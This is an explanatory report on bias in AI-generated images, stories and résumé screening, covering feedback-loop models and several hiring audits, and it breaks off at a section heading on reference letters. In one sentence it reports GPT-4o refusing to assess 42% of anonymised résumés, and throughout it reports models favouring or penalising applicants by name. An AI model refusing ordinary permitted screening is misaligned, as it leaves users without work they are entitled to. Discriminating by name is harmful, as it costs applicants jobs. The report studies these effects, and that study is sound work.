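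Women are 48% of US scientists in the broad category that Gupta and Brown used, but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the images, depending on the version. Between 35% and 42% of the nurses in the images were men, about three times the real share. A general shift towards men exaggerated the skew in engineering and reduced it in nursing, while a general shift towards women does the opposite. The newest version was not better for every occupation, since 98% of its pilots were men, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions.

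Gupta and Brown checked the face-analysis software on only 50 images, and its output matched the human reviewer's judgement on 48. Their results also come mostly from older open models. In their small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 images for each of five occupations, 80% of the programmers were men, compared with 97% to 100% in Stable Diffusion, but all of the construction workers were men.

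### How models describe the people they invent

More women in the stories can also mean more stereotyped text. Mickel and colleagues identified the words that distinguished biographies of women from biographies of men in the same occupation, once for biographies in which the model chose the gender and once for those in which the prompt stated it. They used word embeddings to measure how similar the two sets of words were.

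Even when the prompt didn't mention gender, the models used different words for women and men, and the differences resembled those that appeared when it did. On average this pattern was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o-mini also wrote about women more often. Mickel and colleagues read the distinctive words in context and concluded that familiar stereotypes of women persisted. If each story about a woman is as stereotyped as before, a model that writes more such stories produces more stereotyped text in total.

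The similarity measure shows that the wording differs, but not whether one group is described less favourably. It relies on Word2Vec, an older type of word embedding whose own gender associations may affect the scores. The comparison also needed enough biographies of both women and men, so it left out the occupations in which the models were most one-sided.

Gadhia and colleagues also measured how much the content of OLMo 3's stories varied from one to the next when the prompt stated the character's gender. The base model's stories about women were slightly more varied than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but had little effect on those about women. By the final stage, the stories about women were about half a standard deviation less varied than those about men, so a user who asked for several stories about female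 engineers would tend to get stories more alike than one who asked for several about male engineers.

Post-training made the stories less positive overall, but the drop was smaller for women. Occupation mattered far more than gender for how favourably a story portrayed its main character. In the base model, the gap between teachers and mechanics was about ten times the gap between women and men.

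Most of these gender differences disappeared when OLMo 3 chose the gender itself, but Mickel and colleagues still found different wording when models chose the gender. Both results can be right because the studies examined different models and different features of the text. Gadhia and colleagues scored variety and tone, and a story that calls an engineer "caring" can score as well on tone as one that calls her "decisive". Their scores would not show whether women receive more communal praise and men more agentic praise. That difference matters more in a reference letter, which describes a real person.

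## What a feedback loop is and when it lasts

A skewed story or letter cannot change an occupation by itself. For a skew to pass from one model's outputs to the next model's, six things have to happen in order:

1. Skewed output. The chatbot ranks nursing above engineering for Maria, but not for a boy with the same marks.
2. Use. Maria reads the advice, or a recruiter opens the draft advertisement.
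3. Uptake. Someone's beliefs, writing or decisions move towards the output. Maria starts to picture herself as a nurse, or the recruiter keeps the word "competitive".
4. Changed entry or treatment. Maria applies for a nursing course, or fewer women answer the advertisement.
5. Changed workforce or text. Enough of these choices add up to alter who does the job or what people write about it.
6. Next model. Developers train a new model on the changed text, and its outputs carry the skew forward.

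Many harms never become feedback loops. If screening software rejects Maria because of her first name, she loses a chance at a job. That is just as unfair if no later model learns from the rejection, but the harm is then one-way and ends when the employer drops the software. In a loop, the software's outputs may already have altered the data used to train its replacement.

A loop can also run through text alone. If the recruiter posts the model's advertisement unchanged, a crawler can copy it the next day, even if no applicant reads it. A loop through the workforce takes years, because Maria has to train and find a job before any statistic can reflect her choice.

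The loop also ends if its last link, from the workforce to the model's outputs, breaks. If developers used post-training to keep a model's characters evenly split between men and women, the outputs might still influence readers, but a change in the workforce would no longer change the outputs.

### Beliefs that start false and beliefs that start true

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a healthy bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails within two days. The rumour was false when it began to spread and became true because people acted on it. Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at first.

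Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists in the US kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were shut out of unions and many other jobs went to work for employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, pointing out that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted them.

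The belief that few mechanical engineers are women is true, so it can't be self-fulfilling in Merton's sense. But it can be self-sustaining, meaning that it was true at first and stays true partly because people act on it. If Maria hears that most mechanical engineers are men and chooses nursing for that reason, she helps keep the belief true.

The two kinds of belief can mix. "Women make poor engineers" is a false generalisation, but it could come to look true if teachers and managers gave women less help. A reader might infer the generalisation from many stories in which every engineer is a man, even though it appears in none of them.

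Because it is sometimes hard to say what was true before anyone acted, Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, widens the definition to "false or arbitrary" beliefs and relies on a counterfactual test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. A teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted may teach her better, so that she does well. But if she would have done just as well with a teacher who thought her mediocre, the belief made no difference. The same test works for self-sustaining beliefs. If people stopped hearing that engineers are mostly men and just as few women applied, the belief was not keeping women away.

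Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved mistake the result of their belief for its cause. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know that is why, and nobody concludes that the left is the natural side of the road. People can more easily take the small number of female engineers as proof of what women are suited to.

A prediction can also make itself false, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". If a chatbot told Maria that only one mechanical engineer in nine is a woman, she might become more determined to enter the field, or her school might invite a female engineer to speak.

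### A worked model of slowing and enlarging

Some writers call these loops "runaway". The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), for example, applies the word to hiring tools trained on past data. A runaway loop would enlarge a skew, but other loops might only keep a skew constant or slow its decline.

A small model shows the difference. It is an illustration with assumed values, not a forecast. Let s be women's share of an occupation, and let r be the fraction of jobs that pass to new entrants each year. Let d be women's share of entrants if language models had no influence. Let w be the weight of model outputs in deciding who enters, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (nothing else matters). Women's share of the outputs is

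o = 0.5 + a(s − 0.5),

where a is the skew of the outputs compared with that of the occupation. At a = 1 the outputs mirror the workforce, above 1 they exaggerate its skew, and at 0 they show equal numbers of women and men. A negative a means that they reverse the skew, as some chatbots did in the study by Mickel and colleagues. Each year,

women's share of entrants = (1 − w)d + w·o,

next year's s = (1 − r)s + r × (women's share of entrants).

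For simplicity, the formula treats an even split as no skew, although women are about 47% of US workers.

Suppose that women hold 20% of the jobs, that they would make up 40% of entrants without any influence from models, that 5% of jobs turn over each year, and that w is 0.2. Under mirroring, 20% of the first year's outputs feature women, so women's share of entrants falls from 40% to

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.36,

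or 36%. After a year the occupation is 20.8% women, instead of 21%. The table continues the calculation. The half-life is the time it takes for half of the gap between the current share and the long-run share to close.

| Model outputs | Women after 10 years | Women in the long run | Half-life of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence (w = 0) | 28.0% | 40% | 13.5 years |
| Parity (a = 0) | 28.8% | 42% | 13.5 years |
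| Mirroring (a = 1) | 26.7% | 40% | 17 years |
| Exaggeration (a = 1.5) | 25.6% | 38.6% | 19.5 years |

Mirroring delays the change but doesn't prevent it. Women's share of entrants always lies between their current share of the jobs and 40%, so their share of the jobs keeps moving towards 40%. The gap between their share of the jobs with mirroring and with no influence is widest after about 22 years, at 1.7 percentage points. In an occupation with 100,000 jobs, women would work about 100,000 fewer job-years in total because of the delay.

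Exaggeration has a modest lasting effect, leaving women with 38.6% of the jobs instead of 40%. If no output ever featured a woman, women would be 32% of entrants and their share of the jobs would still rise. Such outputs would push women's share below the original 20% only if w were greater than 0.5. Mirroring could keep the share at 20% only if w were 1, meaning that entrants responded only to the model.

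Mirroring slows change in women's share, whether the share is rising or falling. If only 10% of entrants would otherwise be women, mirroring would slow the fall. In the parity case, the outputs stay the same whatever happens to the workforce, so they are a constant outside influence rather than part of a loop, which is why women's share ends above 40%.

For simplicity, the model treats the people who leave an occupation as a fair sample of its workforce, though women may leave a male-dominated occupation sooner than men do. It also updates the AI outputs every year, whereas real AI models learn partly from old text. If women's share is rising, outputs that match the workforce of ten years ago will slow the change a little more. Finally, w combines use, uptake and the effect on entry in a single number. It would be 0.2 if 40% of potential entrants took an AI model's advice and the advice counted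 for half of their decision. That value is a guess, and the real one is hard to establish.

### How a skew can become permanent

The result depends most on the assumption that d is always 40%. Suppose instead that women hesitate to enter an occupation in which they would be isolated, so that d is 20% while women hold less than 22% of the jobs and 40% once they hold more. Without any influence from models, an occupation that starts at 20% women now stays there, while one that starts at 25% rises to 40%. Both 20% and 40% are equilibria, shares that stay the same once reached.

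With a threshold like this, a small influence can have a permanent effect. If a model mirrors the workforce, women remain 20% of entrants and nothing changes. If it writes about women and men in equal numbers, women become 26% of entrants, and their share of the jobs passes 22% in the eighth year. From then on, d is 40%, so the occupation would end up at 40% women even if people stopped using the model at that point.

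These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate that a loop's effect can be permanent only if new entrants' choices depend so strongly on what earlier people did that more than one outcome can sustain itself.

### Coate and Loury's model of employers' beliefs

Economists have shown how two such outcomes can arise from ordinary decisions, even when nobody prefers working with one group over another. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) modelled employers and two initially identical groups of workers, B and W.

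Each worker first decides whether to pay for training that would qualify them for a better job, then meets an employer at random. The employer can't see whether the worker has trained, so they decide whether to give the worker the better job based on the worker's group and an imperfect test result. All workers want the better job, but employers want to give it only to workers who have trained.

This example uses assumed figures in the simplest version of the model. Half of trained workers pass the test and half get an unclear result. Among untrained workers, 20% get an unclear result and 80% fail. The cost of training is spread evenly from $0 to $10,000 within each group, and the better job is worth $8,000 to a worker. An employer gains $2,000 by giving that job to a trained worker and loses $5,000 by giving it to an untrained one.

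Suppose employers doubt group B and promote only the B workers who pass. Training then raises a B worker's chance of the better job from zero to 50%. That increase is worth $4,000, so only the 40% of B workers whose training would cost less than that will train. Of every 100 B workers, 20 trained and 12 untrained ones get unclear results. An employer who promoted all 32 would gain $40,000 from the trained workers and lose $60,000 on the untrained ones, so it makes sense to refuse.

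Suppose that employers trust group W and also promote the W workers with unclear results. Training then raises a W worker's chance of the better job from 20% to 100%, which is worth $6,400, so 64% of them train. Of every 100 W workers, 32 trained workers and about 7 untrained ones get unclear results. Employers gain $64,000 from promoting the trained ones and lose $36,000 from promoting the untrained ones, so it makes sense to promote workers with unclear results.

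The employers' beliefs about both groups are accurate, but only because employers act on them. If employers had started by trusting group B and doubting group W, the groups would have swapped places. Small mistakes in these beliefs don't change the pattern, since an employer who thought that 45% of B workers had trained would still turn down those with unclear results. Yet if employers trusted both groups, more B workers would get the better job and employers would have more trained workers to choose from.

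An employer who understood the loop could not break it alone. Coate and Loury point out that workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's fairness doesn't change their decision. Merton likewise thought that education alone would not break such loops and that institutions had to change. For example, US bank failures averaged 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929, but only 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began insuring deposits and passed other banking laws.

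In the model, all employers hold the same beliefs. That is a strong assumption about thousands of separate firms, since some might give B workers a chance and discover that their beliefs were wrong. The assumption would be more realistic if most firms relied on the same language model to assess applicants.

Forcing equal results doesn't always change the belief either. Coate and Loury considered a rule that employers must promote both groups at the same rate. Under some conditions, the rule removes the stereotype for good. But in the example above, if B workers were less than an eighth of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply would be to promote some B workers who had failed the test. If employers promoted about 44% of those who failed, training would raise a B worker's chance of promotion only from 55% to 100%. That increase is worth $3,600, so just 36% would train, fewer than before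 the rule, which Coate and Loury call a patronising equilibrium.

### Stable predictions and best predictions

The employers in this model learn from experience, but their own decisions shape that experience. Predictive software can be in the same position. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, also covers predictions that make themselves inaccurate.

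When predictions change the data, developers usually retrain the model on the new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions and if a small change in the model causes only a limited change in the data, but that otherwise it may never settle.

A model is performatively stable when it has the lowest possible error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data changes nothing. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each possible model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

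Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A forecast of 70% then makes the real chance 74%. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, which makes the real chance 74.8%, and so on until both settle at 75%, the stable forecast.

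But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, which makes the coin land heads about 77% of the time. This forecast is off by more than six points, yet its error is lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because it makes the coin more predictable. The same could happen with occupations. A worker's gender is easiest to guess when everyone in the occupation is the same gender, so a system rewarded only for good guesses could do better by making the occupation more segregated.

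Ordinary retraining doesn't aim for that, because it fits each new model to existing data. The more likely problem is a stable model that looks accurate. If its outputs match the current workforce, they will agree with labour statistics even if the model helped shape that workforce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that influence outcomes and produce forecasts that no practical test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

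*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that a model's stability concerns the data it actually produced, while its optimality depends on what would have happened if people had used a different model. A stable model can even be the worst choice. In one example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the usual methods for finding a stable model lead to the one with the highest error.

The theory of Perdomo and colleagues fits occupations imperfectly because it assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever someone releases it. Most of this year's engineers were also engineers last year, so a model's effect depends on the workforce at the time of its release.

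### Police patrols in Oakland

The word "runaway" fits one loop that researchers have studied closely. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the neighbourhood of that colour. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes them more likely to return.

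If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the mix of balls settles at a random value that depends on how many of each colour there were at the start. The police never learn that the rates are equal. If the chance of finding a crime on a visit is 10% in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the police end up going only to the second. The gap in patrols grows because the police record crimes only where they patrol.

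Ensign and colleagues then ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. They compared the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. Estimates of drug use suggested that one of them should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all the patrols. The error was smaller when the records also included crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where officers go. When both kinds of record have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives that neighbourhood about 60% of the patrols.

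They also found a remedy, which was to discard crimes found by patrols in proportion to how often the police visit a neighbourhood. If officers spend 90% of their days in one neighbourhood, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they find there. This brought the simulated patrols close to the correct share. But these results all come from simulations in which patrols and residents both record crime at its true rate, an assumption the researchers admit is doubtful.

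In this model, the records change but the crime rates never do, so the belief that one neighbourhood has all the crime stays false. Biggs would not call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because that would require the world to come to match the belief.

The closest parallel for language models is the route through text, where later models could learn from writing that had become more skewed while the workforce stayed the same. Like the residents' reports, text that people write without a model's help would then limit the error. Hiring software is more like the patrols, because an employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them.

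### Cashiers in French supermarkets

The Oakland simulations can't show whether treating people according to a stereotype changes how they behave. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied this in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. A computer program set the shifts of new cashiers, who had no say in their schedules, so which managers they worked with each day was close to random.

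The researchers gave the managers an Implicit Association Test that measured how readily they linked North African names with poor work. They then compared minority cashiers, whose names suggested North African or sub-Saharan African origins, with other cashiers on how their performance differed under more and less biased managers. If biased managers were simply worse at their jobs, both groups should have done worse under them.

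Only the minority cashiers did worse with biased managers. They were absent more often, spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. The researchers estimate that the lost hours cost them 2.5% of their pay. With unbiased managers, they served 9% more customers than the other cashiers, and the average minority cashier ranked at the 79th percentile for performance, compared with the 53rd overall.

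Glover and colleagues think that biased managers mostly just spoke to minority cashiers less. In a later survey, these cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers at all. Open hostility doesn't seem to have been the cause, since the cashiers did not report that biased managers had disliked them and said these managers were less likely to give them cleaning duties.

Averaged over all days, the minority cashiers and the others performed about equally well, so an employer looking only at these averages would see no reason to change its hiring standards. But the minority cashiers did better than the others when bias was absent, which suggests that the firm had held them to a higher standard when hiring. Biased managers may have made that higher standard look justified by lowering the minority cashiers' performance.

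The researchers inferred this last step, which would close the loop, but did not observe it. They had no data on which cashiers received a second contract, and the managers they studied rarely took part in hiring. The evidence is much stronger for the earlier step, in which a manager's bias affects a cashier's work. A language model could have a similar effect only if its outputs first changed how managers treat their employees.

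## Résumé screening by name

When a language model screens job applications, it can affect who enters an occupation without changing anyone's beliefs. If it rejects Maria's application to an engineering firm, she loses the chance to work there, however keen she is on engineering. Researchers test for such effects with paired audits, in which they submit two profiles that differ only in a name or stated group and compare the results.

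Economists first used this method on human employers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later study by Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms and found a gap of 1.6 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted the later design to test language models instead of employers.

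### Verdicts and similarity scores

A language model can screen résumés in two ways. In the first, the software gives a chatbot a job posting and one candidate's profile and asks whether to call the candidate, "yes" or "no". If the chatbot always writes the more probable answer, a name changes the result only when it changes which answer is more probable.

The second way uses an embedding model, which represents whole documents as numbers, as word embeddings do for single words. The software uses these numbers to score how similar each résumé is to the job description, then passes on the highest-scoring résumés, perhaps the top 10%.

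A slight preference for certain names can matter more when résumés are ranked by score than when a chatbot answers "yes" or "no" to each one. Suppose two résumés, identical except for their names, score 0.731 and 0.730. A chatbot with a similarly slight preference would probably say "yes" to both. But if only the top 10% are selected and the cut-off falls between the two scores, only one gets through. When many candidates are about equally good, tiny differences decide who is selected.

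Chatbots and embedding models are also trained differently. Post-training may teach a chatbot to avoid discrimination. Developers tune embedding models to bring matching texts closer together and push unrelated texts apart, which does not address fair treatment. A chatbot and an embedding model built on the same pretrained model could therefore favour different groups.

### Yes-or-no verdicts from 14 chatbots

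Gao and colleagues created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer in one word. For 13 of the models, they also compared 48,048 pairs of male and female names.

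GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names. It gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It approved only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. The model also favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Of the 12 later models tested on gender, ten favoured women and two showed no clear gap. The table gives some examples.

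| Model | Released | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

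Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training caused the reversal. This explanation would fit the shift towards female characters in chatbots' stories, but the audit compared finished models, so it could not isolate the cause. It also included only one model from 2023, so it can't show that other models of that time favoured White names and men.

GPT-3.5-turbo also approved 91% of candidates, so it did very little screening. Its gap of 2.12 points is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers, but it means approval rates of roughly 92% and 90%. Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap of 3.2 points mattered far more to applicants because so few of them heard back.

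The task was simpler than real screening. The profiles were short lists of schools and jobs, and the postings gave little more than the firm, job title and location. The models answered in one word, so they couldn't weigh a candidate's merits in writing, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, a difference that Gao and colleagues don't explain. The results are averages over all the jobs, so they can't show whether a model favours women for nursing and men for engineering.

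### Rankings by similarity

The best-known audit of embedding models had the opposite result on race. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, added names to more than 500 real résumés and compared them with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. They used three embedding models, all built on the same open language model, and selected the top 10% of résumés for each job. They ran one race test and one gender test for each combination of model and occupation, for a total of 27 of each.

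White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% of the gender tests and female names in 11.1%. The largest gap was between White men's and Black men's names, with White men's names doing better in every test.

It isn't clear why men came out ahead of women when the groups were combined. In Wilson and Caliskan's pairwise comparisons, Black women did better than Black men in two thirds of tests, and White women did slightly better than White men overall.

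The race result depends heavily on the choice of names. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about 5.5 to 1, so Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in Dolma, OLMo's training text. When they chose White and Black names that were equally common, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have favoured common names rather than White ones. That would still harm Black applicants, whose names are less common in text, but an auditor using a different list of names could reach the opposite conclusion.

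Cutting the résumés to only a name and a job title raised the share of gender tests with a significant gap from 63% to 85.2%, and the whole increase came from tests that favoured women. The sparse profiles in the chatbot audit could have had a similar effect.

The 85.1% figure counts tests and doesn't measure the size of the gap. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data for one of the three models, comparing White men with Black men among the top 50 candidates for each job. They divided the lower selection rate by the higher one, so that 1 means equal treatment. This ratio averaged 0.763, just below the 0.8 that US practice often treats as a warning sign of discrimination. It was below 0.8 in 55% of searches, but below 0.666, another common threshold, in only 21%.

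Even these figures could overstate the bias, because the ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher one, so chance alone will push it below 1. If software picked 50 candidates at random from a large pool split evenly between two groups, the ratio would average about 0.81 and would be below 0.8 in 48% of searches. The real pools contained many copies of the same résumés, so chance would not have exactly this effect. But together the two analyses suggest a preference for White men that was consistent across occupations and often small in any one search.

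Embedding models would still encode information about gender if names were removed from résumés. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine embedding models on biographies and found that all of them encoded substantial information about gender, some of which remained after the researchers removed gendered words. Wilson and Caliskan cite earlier research in which women's résumés more often contained words such as "cared" and "volunteered", and men's "repaired" and "competed".

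### How a gap changes an occupation

How much a gap in callback rates changes an occupation's makeup depends on who applies. Suppose 200 women and 800 men apply for engineering jobs, and a model calls back 32% of the women and 30% of the men. It calls back 64 women and 240 men, so women's share rises from 20% of applicants to 21.05% of callbacks.

A two-point gap in callback rates affects women's share of callbacks more when callbacks are scarce. If the model calls back 5% of 200 women and 3% of 800 men, it selects 10 women and 24 men, and women's share is 29.4%. If it calls back 92% of the women and 90% of the men, women's share is 20.4%. For a given applicant pool, women's share depends on the ratio of the two rates, which an audit omits if it reports only the gap in percentage points.

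Averaging callback gaps across occupations can also hide an effect on segregation. Suppose that 800 women and 200 men apply for nursing jobs, and the engineering applicants are the same as before. A stereotyping model selects 32% of the men and 28% of the women for callbacks in engineering, and 32% of the women and 28% of the men in nursing. The two gaps cancel, so an audit that averaged them would show no bias.

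The next table compares that model with one that favours women equally in both occupations. The table's last column gives the dissimilarity index, which is the percentage of women (or men) who would have to change occupation for women and men to be spread across occupations in the same way.

| Model | Average gap in favour of women | Women among engineering callbacks | Women among nursing callbacks | Dissimilarity index |
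|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 0 points | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| 32% of women and 28% of men in both | 4 points | 22.2% | 82.1% | 60% |
| 32% of the usual gender, 28% of the other | 0 points | 17.9% | 82.1% | 64.1% |

The model with no average gap increases segregation, while the model with a clear bias towards women leaves it unchanged. As with the chatbots' stories, favouring women in every job reduces the skew in engineering but increases it in nursing. To predict the effect on occupational skews, we need to know how a model's preferences vary from job to job.

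### Preferences that vary by occupation

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, looked for this kind of variation in 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. They asked six small open models to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", for each job. The models received no résumés, so they could base their choices only on the advertisement and the candidates' genders.

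The results varied widely between models, with Ministral choosing the woman for 1.4% of jobs and Gemma for 87.3%. For some models, these figures mostly reflected the order of the options. When the researchers reversed the order, Ministral chose the woman for 99.9% of jobs. Llama-3.1 chose the woman for 41% of jobs in either order, so the researchers studied it most closely.

Llama-3.1 chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. Across broad groups of occupations, its choices closely followed how often employers explicitly asked for women (a correlation of 0.84), and the pattern remained when the researchers left out advertisements that stated a preference. The model was also more likely to choose the woman when advertisements mentioned empathy or flexible hours, and the man when they mentioned aggression or night shifts.

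Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also compared advertised pay, though only about a third of the advertisements gave a salary. Three of the six models originally chose women for lower-paid jobs on average. The researchers then used the probabilities behind the answers to adjust each model until it chose women for half of the jobs. After this, five of the six chose women for lower-paid jobs on average. The pay difference was about 9% for Llama-3.1 and 57% for Ministral, though Ministral's sensitivity to word order makes its figure doubtful.

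The forced choice probably brought out stereotypes that a yes-or-no audit would miss. When a model must pick one of two identical candidates, a stereotype about the job may be the only thing that separates them. The models that Gao and colleagues tested could call both candidates, as a hiring manager with two strong applicants can.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese audit, found a preference for female names that hardly varied between occupations. The researchers gave five chatbots 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names, and had them score the candidates from 1 to 10. Female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, a statistically significant difference for four of the five models. The gap was about the same for doctors and finance managers as for nurses, and slightly larger for secretaries.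 This pattern resembles the model in the table that favours women equally in both occupations.

Telling the chatbots to ignore names and gender made no significant difference. Removing the names almost eliminated the gap, which was almost inevitable because the two versions of each résumé were then identical. Real applications by women and men differ in other ways, so removing names from them might reduce the gap less. GPT-4o also refused to assess 42% of the résumés without names.

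A model that calls women back more often may still offer them lower pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whether they would hire a candidate and what they would pay. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. With all industries combined, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar.

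### From recommendations to hiring

A recruiter may make the final decision, so the effect of a biased recommendation depends partly on whether the recruiter follows it. The evidence suggests that recruiters don't simply filter out the bias. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) cites an experiment from which Wilson, Sim and colleagues concluded that biased recommendations from a language model alter people's hiring decisions. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) describes earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI sometimes accepted its advice when it was inconsistent.

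The effect would be smaller, but would not disappear, if recruiters followed the model only some of the time. In the engineering example, suppose the recruiter follows the model for half of the applicants and calls back 30% of the others, regardless of gender. Women's callback rate is then 31% instead of 32%, and their share of callbacks is 20.5%.

A model can also pass a bias audit because it evaluates candidates poorly. If it gave every candidate seven out of ten, changing the name would not change the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A recruiter who noticed this would have to choose between the candidates without the model's help, and any bias in the outcome would then come from the recruiter.

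Audits with invented candidates can't show who gets hired. Webster describes a study closer to real hiring, in which Kassir and colleagues examined about 400,000 applicants to 26 employers on a commercial platform. The platform's software, which its developers designed to limit gaps between groups, selected women at 0.98 times the rate of men and Black candidates at 0.93 times the rate of White ones. If 20% of applicants were women, a ratio of 0.98 would make them 19.7% of those selected. But the researchers were affiliated with the platform, and software built for hiring may behave differently from a general chatbot. The candidates also differed in more than their names, so the ratios don't isolate discrimination.

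Courts may eventually obtain evidence that outside researchers can't. Workday, a US company, sells screening software to many large employers. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that it must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated.

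### Which skews screening strengthens

The direction of gender bias depends on the task. Recent chatbots that assess one candidate at a time mostly show a slight preference for women. If they do so in every occupation, as in the Japanese audit, they weaken skews towards men and strengthen skews towards women, with little effect on overall segregation. The models that had to choose between a man and a woman tended to favour the gender people expect in the job, which strengthens skews in both directions.

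Recent chatbots either show no clear racial gap or slightly favour Black names. If that preference is the same in every job, it would raise the share of Black workers among software developers, where it is low, and among nursing assistants, where it is already high. Embedding models could lower that share in both occupations when White applicants have more common names. The evidence on embedding models comes from three models built on one older system, so it is a weak guide to the software employers use now.

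Some of these preferences would not form a feedback loop even if employers acted on them. In the embedding audit, the models' preferences did not follow the gender make-up of each occupation. Female names did better for engineers, for example, although women made up only about 15% of that category. If such preferences stay the same as the workforce changes, they act like the parity outputs in the earlier worked model. The choices that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found are more likely to feed a loop because they followed job stereotypes.

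## Recommendation letters, performance reviews and generated résumés

Paired audits change only the name on an application. But a language model may have written the application or the reference letter, and the wording may also depend on the applicant's name. An employer who judged every document fairly could then still favour one group, because the documents were skewed.

### How identical facts produce different descriptions

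Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for reference letters for Maria and her colleague Daniel, and gives the same facts about both. Each spent four years at an engineering firm, oversaw the replacement of a pumping station and helped two new colleagues settle in.

The model may use different words for the same fact. It could write that Daniel "led the replacement of the pumping station" and that Maria "supported her team through the replacement of the pumping station". It may also give the facts different amounts of space. If seven of the ten sentences in Daniel's letter are about running the project and three are about helping colleagues, 70% of his letter is agentic. If Maria's letter has the opposite balance, 30% of hers is agentic, though no single sentence is unfair.

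The model may also invent details, because three facts are too few to fill a page. It could add that Maria's warmth lifts the whole office, or that Daniel never avoids a hard decision. The manager could delete these claims, but might not notice a difference in emphasis without comparing the two letters.

### Letters from early chatbots

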